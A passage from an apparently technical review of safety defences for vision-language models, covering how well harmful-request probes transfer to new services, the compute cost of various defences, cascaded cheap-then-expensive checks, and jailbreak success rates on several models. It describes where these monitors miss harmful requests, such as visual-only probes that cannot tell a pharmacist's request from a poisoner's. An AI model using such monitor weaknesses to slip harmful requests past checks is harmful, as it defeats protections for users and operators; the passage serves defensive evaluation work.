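Now suppose the harmless requests score 0.5 and 0.8 on the new data, and the harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.7. Any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request also flags the harmless one at 0.8. The AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the threshold.

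In the audit, setting new thresholds using harmless requests from the target benchmark lowered the false-positive rate to 4.2–5.1%, but the probes then caught only 6.4–14.4% of harmful requests on average. Even choosing thresholds with the correct test labels raised this detection rate to only 6.9–14.8%.

Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the target benchmark. Photographs shared between training and test data probably inflate the upper end. The range for unseen photographs, 29.9% to 41.3%, is a fairer comparison and is still far above the transferred probes' results.

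An operator who moves a probe to a new service would therefore need to refit it on harmful and harmless examples from that service. The same risk applies to any defence that uses fitted directions or reference examples, although the audit tested only linear probes on two models.

### Counting model runs

A safety check can require the VLM to process the request again or generate another answer. Processing the request is usually much faster, because the model handles all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates an answer one token at a time.

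| Defence | Extra work per request |
|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Scores internal states that the VLM already computes |
| AdaShield-S | Reads a longer prompt |
| GuardAlign | Runs CLIP on the image patches and reads a longer prompt |
| JRS-Rem | Reads the prompt two more times |
| CrossGuard | Runs a separate guard model on the request |
| ECSO | Judges every answer, and describes the image and answers again if it flags one |
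| PDA | Answers fifteen sub-questions and runs a language model to write and combine them |

The number of model runs is a useful first estimate of how much compute a defence needs because it does not depend on the hardware. But running a small model may take less compute than adding a long warning to a large model's prompt, and some defences do most of their computation only after an alarm. In SIGN's tests, ECSO took an average of 20.96 seconds per image with attacks meant to obtain harmful answers, but 0.70 seconds with attacks that only made the model misidentify the picture, probably because it found few of those answers harmful and stopped after the check.

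### Measured times

GuardAlign increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's running time by about 14% on the 265 harmful questions of SPA-VL and about 9% on MM-SafetyBench. The SPA-VL run took 37 minutes undefended, 42 with GuardAlign and 150 with ETA, or about 8.4, 9.5 and 34 seconds per question. The MM-SafetyBench run took 5 hours 2 minutes undefended, 5 hours 28 minutes with GuardAlign and 13 hours 40 minutes with ETA. GuardAlign's increases are modest, but the paper's abstract says its detection requires no additional computation.

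These tests probably exaggerate ETA's disadvantage in ordinary use. ETA searches for safer sentences only when both of its checks find a problem, which happens far more often on a set of harmful questions than in a service where one request in a thousand is harmful.

The times in the shortcut audit were much shorter because they excluded generating an answer. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the cached probe added 0.234 milliseconds, while an independent safety pass added 95.82 milliseconds, or 45.27 milliseconds when it reused the stored image computations. On SmolVLM2, the probe took 0.226 milliseconds and the safety pass took 223.41 milliseconds, or 31.84 milliseconds with reuse.

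SIGN took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 4.45 seconds for AMIA on the attacks meant to obtain harmful answers. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, took 0.06 seconds but protected less well.

These figures cannot be ranked against each other because they were measured differently. GuardAlign's times were measured on A6000 graphics cards and include generating the answers. The audit used an H20 card and processed one request at a time. SIGN's figure is an average over six models and excludes the time the VLM takes to answer.

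### A cheap check before an expensive one

An operator can reduce the average cost by running the cached probe on every request and the safety pass only on those it flags. If the probe flags 6% of requests, the average added time on Qwen3-VL-8B is

0.234 + 0.06 × 95.82 ≈ 6.0 milliseconds,

about one sixteenth of the time needed to run the safety pass on everything.

In the service with 100,000 requests, suppose the probe flags 6,000, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The safety pass then confirms 90% of those harmful requests and 5% of the 5,910 harmless ones. This leaves 81 correct flags and about 296 false ones, so the share of correct flags rises to about 21%. Missed harmful requests also rise, from 10 to 19. Even a perfect safety pass would miss 10 of these, because the probe never flagged them.

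This calculation assumes that the safety pass has the same error rate on flagged requests as on others, and actual results can fall well short of it. In the audit's tests on SmolVLM2, requiring both checks to flag a request reduced false positives to zero, but the share of harmful requests caught fell from 34.9% to 4.2% on VSCBench and from 40.3% to 16.9% on MSSBench.

The team also tried the opposite arrangement, running the safety pass on every request the probe had not flagged. This sent more than 90% of requests to the more compute-intensive check, yet caught fewer harmful requests than the better check did alone. Because either check could raise a false alarm, they needed stricter thresholds to stay within the same 5% limit.

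To detect cross-modal harm, the low-compute check must also be able to use the question. The audit's cached probe reads only visual tokens, so it would send both the pharmacist's and the poisoner's requests to the safety pass, or neither. A probe on the last prompt token would need only slightly more compute, and its output could at least differ between the two requests.

### Which models the results cover

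Most of these defence results come from small or outdated models. Zhu and colleagues tested the full GuardAlign method on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. SIGN's tests used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL in similar or smaller sizes, and the audit used two small open models. The widest comparison of defences used GPT-4o. Barrios and Barrios tested newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but only on labelling requests as safe or unsafe, without an added defence.

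The base-rate calculation and the limit on what changing the threshold can fix apply to any model. The measured rates are much less likely to carry over, because a stronger model may decode a disguised request that a weaker one cannot read, or may recognise it and refuse. The MML attack succeeded in 56.6% of cases on GPT-4o, 15.3% on GPT-5, 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.
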